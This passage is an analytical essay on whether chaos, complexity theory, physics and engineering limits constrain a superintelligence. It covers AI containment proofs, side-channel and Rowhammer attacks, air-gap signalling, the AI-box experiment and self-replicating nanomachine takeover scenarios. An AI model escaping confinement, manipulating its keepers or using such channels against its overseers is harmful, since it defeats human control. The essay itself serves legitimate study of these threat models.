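Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The example strips pinball down to a frictionless ball bouncing between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. Suppose the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player expected. It then hits a part of the disk that faces a slightly different way, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. By the time the ball has crossed the 5 cm gap, the error has grown by a factor of at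 least

2*L*/*R* = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

where *L* is the gap and *R* the radius. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, because 5¹² is about 244 million. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss altogether. Starting with a smaller error wouldn't help, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle: pinning down the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict more than 12 bounces.

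Better instruments extend predictions surprisingly little. If errors doubled at each bounce, measuring a thousand times more precisely would let us predict about ten more bounces, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With Heninger's fivefold growth, it would add about four. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude more generally that the length of a prediction grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement. They add that a chaotic system can still have predictable statistics. For example, a particular day in Paris next July will probably be warmer than a day in January, even though nobody can forecast its temperature. In some systems, however, even the statistics change unpredictably.

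Chaos does rule out one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a confined AI that says something to its keeper, slightly changing the keeper's tone of voice with the next person and starting a chain of events that ends in lethal nanofactories. Such a chain will include a step that no intelligence could predict. AI Impacts also notes that few people's worries about AI depend on a plan like this.

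The same page applies the argument to people. Neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically become important in less than a second. An AI therefore couldn't simulate someone's brain exactly, try a thousand speeches on the simulation and pick the one that worked. That seems right, but con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts accepts that people are often predictable in ordinary ways and says it has not checked how well the most skilled human brainwashers do, which would be the obvious test.

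### How close people are to the limit

A limit on prediction matters for these scenarios mainly if human forecasters are already close to it, which would leave a superintelligence little room to improve on them. Otherwise, a superintelligence could predict far better than any human without reaching the limit.

The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes this point by applying the argument to humans. The argument is that chaos is common, plans need predictions, and chaotic systems can't be predicted, so nothing can plan very well. If that ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out people, who plan well enough to build power stations. A sound version would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are to find, which is hard to believe for anyone who expects science to keep progressing.

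In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, Kaj Sotala offers some evidence from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournament. Participants answered questions such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. The organisers scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the score for guessing. In the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

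Some forecasters tripled their forecasting horizon with a few hours' extra thought a day. That would be impossible if world politics behaved like the pinball table, so the ordinary forecasters must have been making avoidable mistakes. Sotala suggests that a machine could avoid more of them, since people can usually hold only about three causes in mind when they imagine how something will unfold, while software could track thousands.

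But the tournament only compares ordinary forecasters with the best ones, so it doesn't show how much better than the best a forecaster could be. Sotala also cites Tetlock's earlier study, in which experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than newspaper readers'. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, discussing that result, ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would have been very different, and it is hard to see what data anyone could have collected in 1880 to predict it.

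Weather forecasting is a better test, because meteorologists have estimates of the limit and a daily record of how accurate their forecasts are. By one old estimate, learning to forecast from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models now train on about 40 years of records and beat the best physics-based models on many measures. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is possible because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions of the air, where errors grow quickest. A model trained on such data would learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without reproducing their rapid error growth.

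They checked this with Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was useful for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps, and so has to deal with faster changes, was useful for 2.0 days, and its small errors grew much more like those in a physics-based simulation. So the chaos was real, but the AI models could forecast large-scale weather without following all of it. Anyone who proposes a limit on prediction should therefore say which quantity is unpredictable and at what level of detail.

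Forecasters usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) reached 33 days, but for weather that had already happened. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting conditions until the AI model GraphCast reproduced the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and every case improved. The 33-day result came from a smaller set of 61 cases, which they computed with more decimal places.

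This shows that suitable starting conditions exist for the model. As Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, it doesn't show that anyone could find them without knowing the outcome. When they fed the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults. The work of Hassanzadeh and colleagues gives another reason for caution. If AI weather models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors, an accurate month-long forecast may be easier to achieve with such a model than the real atmosphere would allow. The two-week limit now looks less firm, but a superintelligence with today's weather stations might still be unable to predict whether it will rain a month from now.

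### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players can keep a ball going for a very long time, even if the game is unpredictable after 12 bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, and avoid the disks. Heninger takes this as support for the argument, since the players have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. But it also weakens the argument, because players can get a high score without predicting the chaotic part.

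Steering is often easier than predicting because a controller can correct errors before they grow large. Suppose a device could measure the position of Heninger's ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the device would then correct it. The device only has to predict one bounce ahead, so it could keep steering the ball for thousands of bounces. Similarly, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out that a rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although the pendulum moves chaotically when left alone.

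Unlike a pure forecaster, the device needs a continuing view of the ball and some means of pushing it. An AI with cameras, money and a thousand employees has both, so chaos is a much smaller obstacle to it than to an AI that has neither because it sends one message out of a box and then waits. The first AI can try something, see what happens and try something else, which is how people run companies and armies.

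Sensitivity to small disturbances can even help, since a small push in the right place may have a large effect. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) considers using this to weaken or divert storms. Its method runs many slightly different forecasts, finds one with a better outcome and looks for the small change that leads to it. Physics appears to allow steering cyclones this way, but nobody can currently do it. It would require a good forecast for the next few days and equipment that can alter a large volume of air. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) reports that no study had succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world, and its own method works only over short periods, before chaotic effects dominate.

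### Hard problems and undecidable ones

An AI with perfect information about a system that isn't chaotic may still face a calculation that takes too long. The best-known question about this is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

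For example, someone might ask whether a van can visit 20 towns and return home in under 1,000 km. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but finding one by brute force could mean checking about 60 million billion routes. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, no method, not even one devised by a superintelligence, will solve every problem of this kind quickly as the problems get larger.

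The statement concerns the hardest cases, so a method could still be fast on nearly all the cases that come up. It also concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, so it doesn't determine how hard a particular problem with 20 towns or 20,000 is. In 2009 David Applegate and colleagues published a proof that a route they had found through 85,900 points was the shortest possible, even though route-finding is as hard as anything in NP. Planners can also usually settle for less than the best. A delivery company has no reason to improve on a route within 1 percent of the shortest, and someone designing a molecule only needs one that works.

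A proof that P and NP differ would not make passwords safe either. Encryption needs problems that are hard in almost every case, and a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in most others. In the SmartVault example, one possible exception was enough to defeat a guarantee of honesty. One family of hard problems would likewise refute the claim that an AI could solve everything, but scenarios about AI seldom depend on that claim.

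The other argument from computer science is about whether people can control an AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can decide, in every case, whether another program will eventually stop.

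No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If such a checker existed, we could take any program *T* that does nothing to the outside world and write a new program that runs *T* and then harms people. The new program would be harmful if and only if *T* stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any such *T* stops, which Turing showed no program can do.

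The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the new program being intelligent, and that program could be just a few lines long. The same reasoning shows that no program can decide in every case whether a piece of software will delete someone's files, yet people write software that they have good reason to think won't. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that an undecidable problem can have many solvable instances. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

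Engineers can also refuse to run any program whose safety they haven't established, so they don't have to judge every possible program. A checker that returns "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and blocks everything except "safe", doesn't contradict the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping the AI when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise, and a cautious checker doesn't meet that definition because it blocks some harmless programs. Time limits help too, because engineers can find out whether a program stops within an hour by running it in isolation for an hour, even though no method can determine in general whether a program will ever stop.

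Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting AI to programs people can verify would make it useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, because those problems require running arbitrary calculations on data about the whole world. They may be right that nobody will ever verify a useful superintelligence, but that is an engineering claim, which the theorem doesn't prove. Their practical conclusion, milder than their title, is that checking for harm will always have some error rate, though it could be arbitrarily small. The theorem also limits the AI, which has no infallible way of telling what an arbitrary program will do, including a successor it might write.

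### What light and heat rule out

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km in a second. Light takes at least 67 milliseconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side of the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. In 67 milliseconds, such a machine would do as much thinking as a person does in 11 minutes, and a reply would take as long again to arrive. An AI spread over several continents couldn't think at that speed as a single mind, and would have to work more like a group of separate minds that exchange messages.

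Light takes more than a second to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so no AI on Earth could steer a Martian robot around a falling rock. A reply from the nearest star would arrive more than eight years after the question was sent. These delays rule out scenarios in which an AI reacts at once to distant events, but not scenarios set on Earth, where human opponents need about a fifth of a second to react to a light coming on.

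Energy also limits computation. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. AI Impacts reports an estimate that, on the energy a brain uses, Landauer's limit would allow about 10²² to 10²³ operations a second. Estimates based on what brain tissue seems to accomplish, such as the work done by the retina, put the brain at only 10¹² to 10¹⁵. These numbers are very rough, and estimates by other methods range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³. But if the tissue-based estimates are anywhere near right, physics would allow a machine to do millions of times more computing than a brain on the same power, so Landauer's limit would not keep AI at a human level.

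Present-day machines are nowhere near that efficient, so an AI in the next few years would first run into practical limits on power stations, grid connections and cooling. Self-replicating nanomachines would also need a source of energy and a way to shed the heat they produced.

Landauer's limit does rule out brute force on a large enough scale. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An ordinary computer that only counted through them, erasing one bit at each step, would use about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules at room temperature, more than the Sun gives off in 10²² years. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this energy requirement, and a quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to around 10³⁸, which is still far too many at a billion steps a second. But an AI wouldn't have to guess the key to get it. It could look for a flaw in the software, bribe someone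 who had a copy, or pick the key up through a side channel.

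## Precedents from security research and from nature

In 2023, security researchers recovered a secret key from a smart card by filming the card reader's power light with an ordinary security camera 16 metres away. Most people would probably have said beforehand that nobody could do this.

In the argument from precedent, a case like this sets a lower bound, because a superintelligence with the same equipment could do at least as much.

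A dialogue on the discussion forum LessWrong presents such cases as a quiz show. It comes from discarded 2024 drafts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. A host asks two contestants what a superintelligence could do. One contestant, Soberskeptic, protests that nobody can know this without seeing one, then answers from common sense. The other, Oldhand, knows computer security.

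Three of the six questions are about computers, and the host settles each by citing published research. Another is about faster-than-light travel, the only feat that gets a "no". One of the remaining two leads to algae and trees, which are factories that already copy themselves, and the other to the AI-box experiment, in which a person playing an AI tries to talk a keeper into releasing it. In *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander also uses a precedent from nature, calling biological life "a pretty strong existence proof" for molecular machines.

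In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection to the step from people to superintelligence. Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that we can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will pass humans in the same sense.

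The argument from precedent works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as the system is at least as good at security research as the researchers who filmed the light. Pinker's point about experiment is harder to dismiss, because they could buy devices, test them and pick the ones that leaked. A confined AI might have only its own machine and whatever it had read, though that could include the researchers' paper.

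### Three results and their conditions

In *Video-Based Cryptanalysis*, Nassi, Iluz and colleagues (2023) twice recovered a cryptographic key by filming the flicker of a power light, which Soberskeptic thinks would be too faint and too fast for a video camera to catch. Besides the 256-bit key from the smart card, they recovered a 378-bit key from a Samsung Galaxy S8, using an iPhone as the camera. The light they filmed in that case was on a pair of speakers plugged into the USB hub that was charging the phone.

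According to Hackread, a technology news site, the attack needs a camera with a direct line of sight and 65 minutes of footage. The device has to keep using its key throughout and run encryption software with a suitable flaw. On their website, Nassi and colleagues say the fault is in the software, not the light. They recommend installing the latest version, though they can't promise that it has no undiscovered flaws. *Your LEDs Could Be Leaking Your Encryption Keys* (2023), an article on a cryptography website, calls the attack "practically infeasible in production" but also the start of a new area of research.

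The phone's key was for SIKE, an encryption scheme that mathematicians had broken in 2022 with an ordinary computer. Their attack was already an easier way to get a SIKE key when the paper came out.

Nearly all software relies on one part of a computer's memory staying unchanged when another part is used. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, found that common memory chips don't guarantee this, so a program can alter data it has no permission to touch. The fault is now known as Rowhammer.

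Here the researchers also measured how common the fault was. *RowHammer* (2016) reports that they tested 129 memory modules made between 2008 and 2014 and found the fault in 110, including every module from 2012 and 2013. Turning the fault into an attack takes further work, however. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, had working attacks, one of which escaped from a sandbox, but they still didn't know how many machines were vulnerable or how many of those could be fixed.

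The quiz question on the radio result describes a computer stripped of its wireless chip, ports, lights, speakers and hard drive, leaving little more than a processor and memory. The host asks whether this is enough to stop a superintelligence inside from communicating. It isn't, as shown by the mobile-phone signal used earlier to test the air gap. *GSMem* (Guri, Kachlon and colleagues, 2015) reports sending this signal between 1 and 5.5 metres to a standard phone, and more than 30 metres to a dedicated receiver.

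Guri and colleagues had to compromise the phone first. The signal also goes only one way, so an AI using it would get no confirmation that anyone had received it.

Ten years later, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) opened an episode with a list of seemingly magical feats from the wilder writing about superintelligence, including escaping from a data centre by crossing an air gap. Researchers had by then shown that a message could cross an air gap, but not that a whole AI could.

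### What a proof can guarantee

The host uses the memory fault to answer a question that looks mathematical. In the thought experiment, engineers have proved that a program never writes to a certain area of memory. A machine has verified the proof, which covers all the other software on the computer and goes down to the layout of the transistors. The question is whether a superintelligence inside that program could still write to that area.

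Soberskeptic says no, because nothing can disobey a valid proof. Oldhand says yes, and the host sides with Oldhand.

Soberskeptic is right about the mathematics. What the engineers have proved is a conditional statement: *if* the hardware behaves as the model describes, the program never writes there. That statement stays true whatever the superintelligence does. But a real chip may not behave as the model describes, and then the theorem doesn't apply to it. In symbols, with *H* for "the hardware matches the model",

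P(breach) = P(not *H*) × P(breach | not *H*)

There is no term for a breach when *H* is true, because the proof has eliminated it.

Suppose the model assumes that parts of memory never disturb one another, and the computer contains one of the 129 tested modules, picked at random. The assumption is then false about 85 percent of the time (110/129), so the proof guarantees only that the chance of a breach is at most about 85 percent.

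The other factor depends on what is inside the program. A spreadsheet will almost never cause damage by triggering the fault accidentally, while a skilled attacker might do so on purpose. The same proof on the same chip therefore gives less assurance against a clever opponent, who will look for places where the model is wrong.

Engineers can respond by testing each module before they use it, or by adding the disturbance to the model and proving the theorem again. The opponent then has to find something else that the model leaves out. Rowhammer shows that very widely used hardware had such a gap for years, but not that there will always be another. The host's unqualified "yes" is therefore justified for computers with susceptible memory but is a guess about the rest.

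People can also read too much into a proof that an attack exists. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that an internal version of the company's AI, Claude, found the results. One paper describes a faster way for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards. Rumours of a broken code had circulated for two weeks, including false claims about RSA, an older, very widely used method.

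But the new method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses. On keys of realistic size it is far slower than known attacks, and no quantum computer can yet run any of these methods at that scale. Knodel (2026) concludes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof does not by itself establish the security consequences people attribute to it.

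The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had also made separate, unpublished advances, and that these prompted a joint warning from American security agencies on 2 December. A day later, Google and Mozilla said they would move away from P-256, another widely used encryption standard. As far as thezvi could tell, nobody had "cracked" it. Still, the cryptographers who called the lattice result harmless were judging only that attack, so their verdict couldn't cover attacks they hadn't seen.

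### From some devices to this device

After the question about the power light, the host says that a superintelligence can definitely do this to many current devices. Even if that is true, the device that matters in a given scenario may not be one of them.

Suppose someone who has never heard of the power-light research thinks there is a 1 percent chance that anyone could recover a key this way from any device at all. This person also guesses that if the trick works anywhere, it works on a tenth of devices. (Oldhand puts the chance for a randomly selected device at 10 percent, before the host gives the answer.) The estimate for one particular device is then

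0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now the person reads the paper. The chance that it works on some device jumps from 1 percent to 100 percent, and the estimate for the particular device becomes

1 × 0.10 = 0.10, or 1 in 10.

Both estimates have risen a hundredfold. It is now certain that some device is unsafe, but this device is still probably safe.

The tenth covers only devices that leak. The attacker also needs a camera with a clear view of the light, which might be available for one device in five, and a key that stays in use for an hour, which might be true of one in four. If these conditions are independent, the estimate falls to

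0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

An attacker who would be happy with any key is in a much better position. Among 1,000 such devices, the chance that at least one meets every condition is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

So the same precedent can mean that any given key is fairly safe but that at least one key is almost certainly exposed. The chance of at least one exposure would be lower if the devices all ran the same software, because they would then tend to be safe or vulnerable together. An attacker who could move the camera, or get the device to use its key more often, could make the conditions more favorable.

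These numbers are invented, apart from Oldhand's 10 percent, which is a guess by a fictional character. For memory from 2012 or 2013, the share of modules with the fault was measured, and it was 100 percent among those tested. Going from "some modules have this fault" to "this module has it" therefore lowers the probability very little, at least for the fault itself. For the radio signal, the same step lowers the probability a great deal if the computer sits in a metal room where nobody carries a phone.

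A precedent should also raise the estimate a little for devices that don't meet its conditions. Someone who learns that a speaker's light can reveal a phone's key has reason to suspect there are other leaks nobody has published. The strength of that suspicion should depend on how often people who look for such leaks find them.

### A quiz made of successes

We can't learn that from the quiz, because its writer chose computer questions already known to have an impressive "yes" as the answer. Researchers rarely publish their failures, such as an unsuccessful attempt to extract a key from a desk lamp. If they had tried 1,000 outlandish attacks, a quiz writer could fill a show with the same five successes whether five attacks had worked or 900.

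The power-light research has the same gap on a smaller scale. Nassi and colleagues list at least six vulnerable card readers from five manufacturers, and think other devices are probably vulnerable too. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of readers tested.

After the first question, Soberskeptic complains that the host has led with something provable to make people accept stranger things later. By the question about the stripped computer, he has learned to expect that the answer will involve some amazing trick that somebody has already done, and he gets it right. He has learned how this host picks questions but knows no more about radio than he did at the start. Oldhand congratulates him and adds that real life works the same way, even when nobody knows the answer yet. A list of known answers is poor evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

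Oldhand later describes the exercise more modestly. Apart from the question about faster-than-light travel, it was about what clever people, and in one case natural selection, had already managed from a poor starting position, rather than what a superintelligence could do. The purpose was to break the habit of confidently declaring something difficult impossible because one can't immediately see how to do it.

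Selection bias doesn't weaken that argument when it is used against a universal claim. "Nobody could ever get a key from a power light" is false if one team has done it once, however many others failed. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that Rowhammer would be far less notorious if its discoverers had only argued that it was possible in theory. The demonstration is enough to show that Soberskeptic's confident "obviously not" was a mistake.

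Judging the habit more generally takes a fairer sample. Someone could list a hundred feats before anybody had attempted them, ask people which were impossible, and count how many of the "impossible" ones were later achieved. Until then, the quiz, like Rainbolt's skill at GeoGuessr, is evidence only against a "no" that rests on failing to think of a method, not against one that names an obstacle, such as the lack of a receiver.

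Naming an obstacle to one route doesn't rule out the others. Alexander imagines telling someone that the CIA could kill him if it wanted to. When the person asks for one way, Alexander suggests a gun, and the person plans to wear a bulletproof vest and declares himself invincible. Updating a card reader's software in response to the power-light result likewise closes one route and leaves an unknown number of others. But the CIA comparison works because everybody already knows that a state agency has many ways to kill one unprotected person, whereas it is disputed whether a confined AI has many ways out.

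### The one "no"

The quiz's one "no" was for faster-than-light travel. A list of precedents can't justify that answer, because the absence of a precedent usually means only that nobody has managed the feat yet. One reader thought the question didn't belong in the quiz, since the questions around it were all about things somebody had done.

The question is whether even a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light without first sending a wormhole receiver ahead by a slower route. Soberskeptic suspects that it couldn't but says that nobody can know the ultimate limits of technology. Oldhand says it definitely couldn't, partly because of the light-speed limit in ordinary physics and partly as an inference from the apparent emptiness of the universe.

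The argument starts from population growth. If each pair of parents had four children every hundred years, a species would double every century. In 10,000 years it would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, if it had enough room. In that time, ships limited to the speed of light could travel at most 10,000 light years, roughly a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. With much faster ships, one expanding species could fill a large part of the universe early in its history. Yet nobody has mined out the asteroid belt or surrounded the visible stars with solar panels.

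The Sun's age is also relevant to whether civilisations could travel faster than light. According to Oldhand, the Sun formed early compared with all the stars that will ever be able to support life. One explanation is that expanding civilisations eventually take the available planets, so new species can only appear before that happens. If those civilisations could travel faster than light, they would take the planets sooner, and we would expect to find ourselves even earlier in the universe's history than we do.

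Soberskeptic suggests that the aliens may be hiding or may choose not to spread. Oldhand replies that this explanation would require practically every species that ever arose to make the same choice.

Readers on LessWrong raised better objections. Several pointed out that life may be extremely rare, in which case the sky would look empty even if faster-than-light travel were easy. Let *a* be the probability that no other civilisation exists in the observable universe. The sky would look empty with probability at least *a* if such travel were possible, and at most 1 if it were not. An empty sky therefore multiplies the odds that such travel is possible by at least *a*. For someone who puts *a* at 0.3, it reduces those odds by at most a factor of about three.

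A defender answered that if life were so rare, we should expect to find ourselves in an older universe, where life had more time to begin. But two other readers noticed that this effect would work against the one in the original argument. Fast travel makes an early start more likely for a species like ours, while rare life makes a late start more likely, so a universe with both might look about as old as ours. We can't use the universe's age alone to determine whether aliens exist, whether they would spread and how fast they could travel.

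The claim that the Sun is early is also open to question, because it assumes that red dwarfs, small stars that last far longer than the Sun, can support complex life. One reader argued that if they can't, the Sun isn't early for a star of its type and the inference fails. The same reader noted that a drive might be good enough to reach other stars but not other galaxies, so it wouldn't bring distant aliens within reach.

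Others doubted that people can treat their own place in history as a random draw. One imagined a species whose members each have ten children until the whole population dies out at once. Each member could reason that it probably belongs to the last generation, because most members do, even without any evidence from the world around it. Someone replied that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong, since most members who followed it would be correct.

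These objections weaken the part of the argument based on observations of the sky, so the argument depends mostly on physics. They don't make faster-than-light travel look likely, and some of the people who raised them agreed with Oldhand's answer.

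## Engineering reviews of self-replicating nanomachines

The most disputed scenario comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky first posted in June 2022. An AI orders biological parts over the internet and gets someone to assemble them into a crude molecular factory. The factory builds better machines, leading eventually to ones about the size of bacteria that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves out of air, without any help from human industry. In Yudkowsky's account, these machines then kill everyone.

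Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful AI could do, so he isn't predicting that an AI would choose this plan. Researchers had carried out the power-light attack, but nobody has built machines like these, so Yudkowsky relies on "pretty detailed analysis" of what physics permits. Much of that analysis goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, and scientists have argued for decades about how much it establishes.

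### Drexler and Smalley

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a flask collide at random. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny rigid machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) works out possible designs for such machines, including their gears. He chose parts because he could analyse them. The computers in the book, for example, use sliding diamond rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics.

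Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that a machine placing atoms would need several "fingers" around each one, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters in which Drexler and Smalley argued about this.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a reacting molecule are bonded to their neighbours, he argued, so the machine only has to position the molecule. Smalley then asked whether the machine would use something like an enzyme. If it did, he wrote, it would need water and could never make steel or a silicon crystal. Otherwise, it would need a chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler responded by describing a desktop factory with computers and conveyors, but no enzymes and no "roaming, replicating nanobots".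 Smalley ended by comparing chemistry to love, which nobody can bring about by pushing a boy and a girl together. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause some reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short".

Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler hadn't proposed. The short list was a more serious objection, and only experiments could settle it. Drexler's factory also differs from Yudkowsky's scenario, because a factory on a desk can have a power cable and a supply of purified chemicals, while machines that live outdoors would have to do without both.

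### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent review. In 2003 Congress ordered a narrower one, on whether self-assembling molecules could be useful in manufacturing, and the National Research Council committee decided to consider Drexler's kind of factory as well. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the committee accepted that the arguments for such factories used established science, but found them hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. A calculation can show that a molecular gear would hold together once it existed without showing how to make one. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast the factories would run, how much energy they would waste or how many errors they would make.

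Mistakes matter because they accumulate. If each step fails with probability ε, then

P(*n* steps without an error) = (1 − ε)ⁿ

A ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, has more than 100,000 atoms. A machine that assembled something of that size two atoms at a time would need about 50,000 steps. For half its products to be flawless, it could make only one error in about 72,000 steps on average. Cells and factories check parts and throw out the bad ones, so this requirement doesn't make the machines impossible, but a design is incomplete until it includes such checking.

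The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't indicate whether the technology will be built. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the calculations to things people can make. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later found "little consensus" about whether the technology was feasible or when it might arrive.

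### What anyone had built by 2023

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what had happened since. The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, in which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle were the chief figures. Its plan had four stages: build with diamond by mechanical force, assemble complicated structures that way, run many tools in parallel, and make a factory that can copy itself. The group hoped to finish the first three by 2023.

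Nearly all the work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. A tool that small can't grip its cargo and let go, so it has to bond to the cargo and then tear itself away. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing a hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping the hand off. In the simulation, the best version of the tool failed to deposit the carbon four times out of five. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The first paper also predicted that two tools would fuse if their tips met, which is a problem for a factory that uses many of them close together.

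Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had written a sceptical critique of the idea in 2004 before joining the project. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The group changed to silicon and had more success, including a tiny switch that it could flip by mechanical force.

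By 2023, the project had not completed its first stage. titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. Moriarty said nobody had yet used this kind of microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010. In a comment under titotal's post, he said he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria because the old word made people worry that there was no known way to build with diamond. The new term covers many more materials, which makes the scenario more plausible, but it also means the old calculations provide somewhat less support, since they were largely about diamond.

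### Carbon on silicon

titotal called the research "fairly dead", but it has since revived. Freitas and Merkle are among the authors of new experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, presented the company's microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a flat surface. In the inverted version, single molecules standing upright on a surface act as the needles, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule can both produce an image of the chip and carry atoms to it.

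Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this microscope to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon rather than diamond. With the voltage off, they pressed each pair against a spot they had prepared on the chip, and it landed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts. They then added a second pair beside the first and lengthened each pair into a chain of four atoms. The four steps had success rates between 84 and 97 percent. If the steps are independent, the whole eight-atom pattern would form correctly about 70 percent of the time. The largest pattern in the paper is an X of 18 atoms.

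Smalley had said that pushing molecules together would usually give the wrong reaction. Here it gave the right one 93 percent of the time, with no enzyme and no water. But his list is still short. The company's papers add only a few entries, such as removing hydrogen and, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), removing silicon atoms.

An error rate of about one in 15 is also nearly 5,000 times too high for the ribosome-sized product. Each carbon pair needs a new tool molecule, which chemists make by conventional methods. The carbon experiments took place at four degrees above absolute zero. A step that nobody had demonstrated in 2023 now works on silicon, but no one has yet run many such tools in parallel or used them to build another tool.

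### Living outdoors

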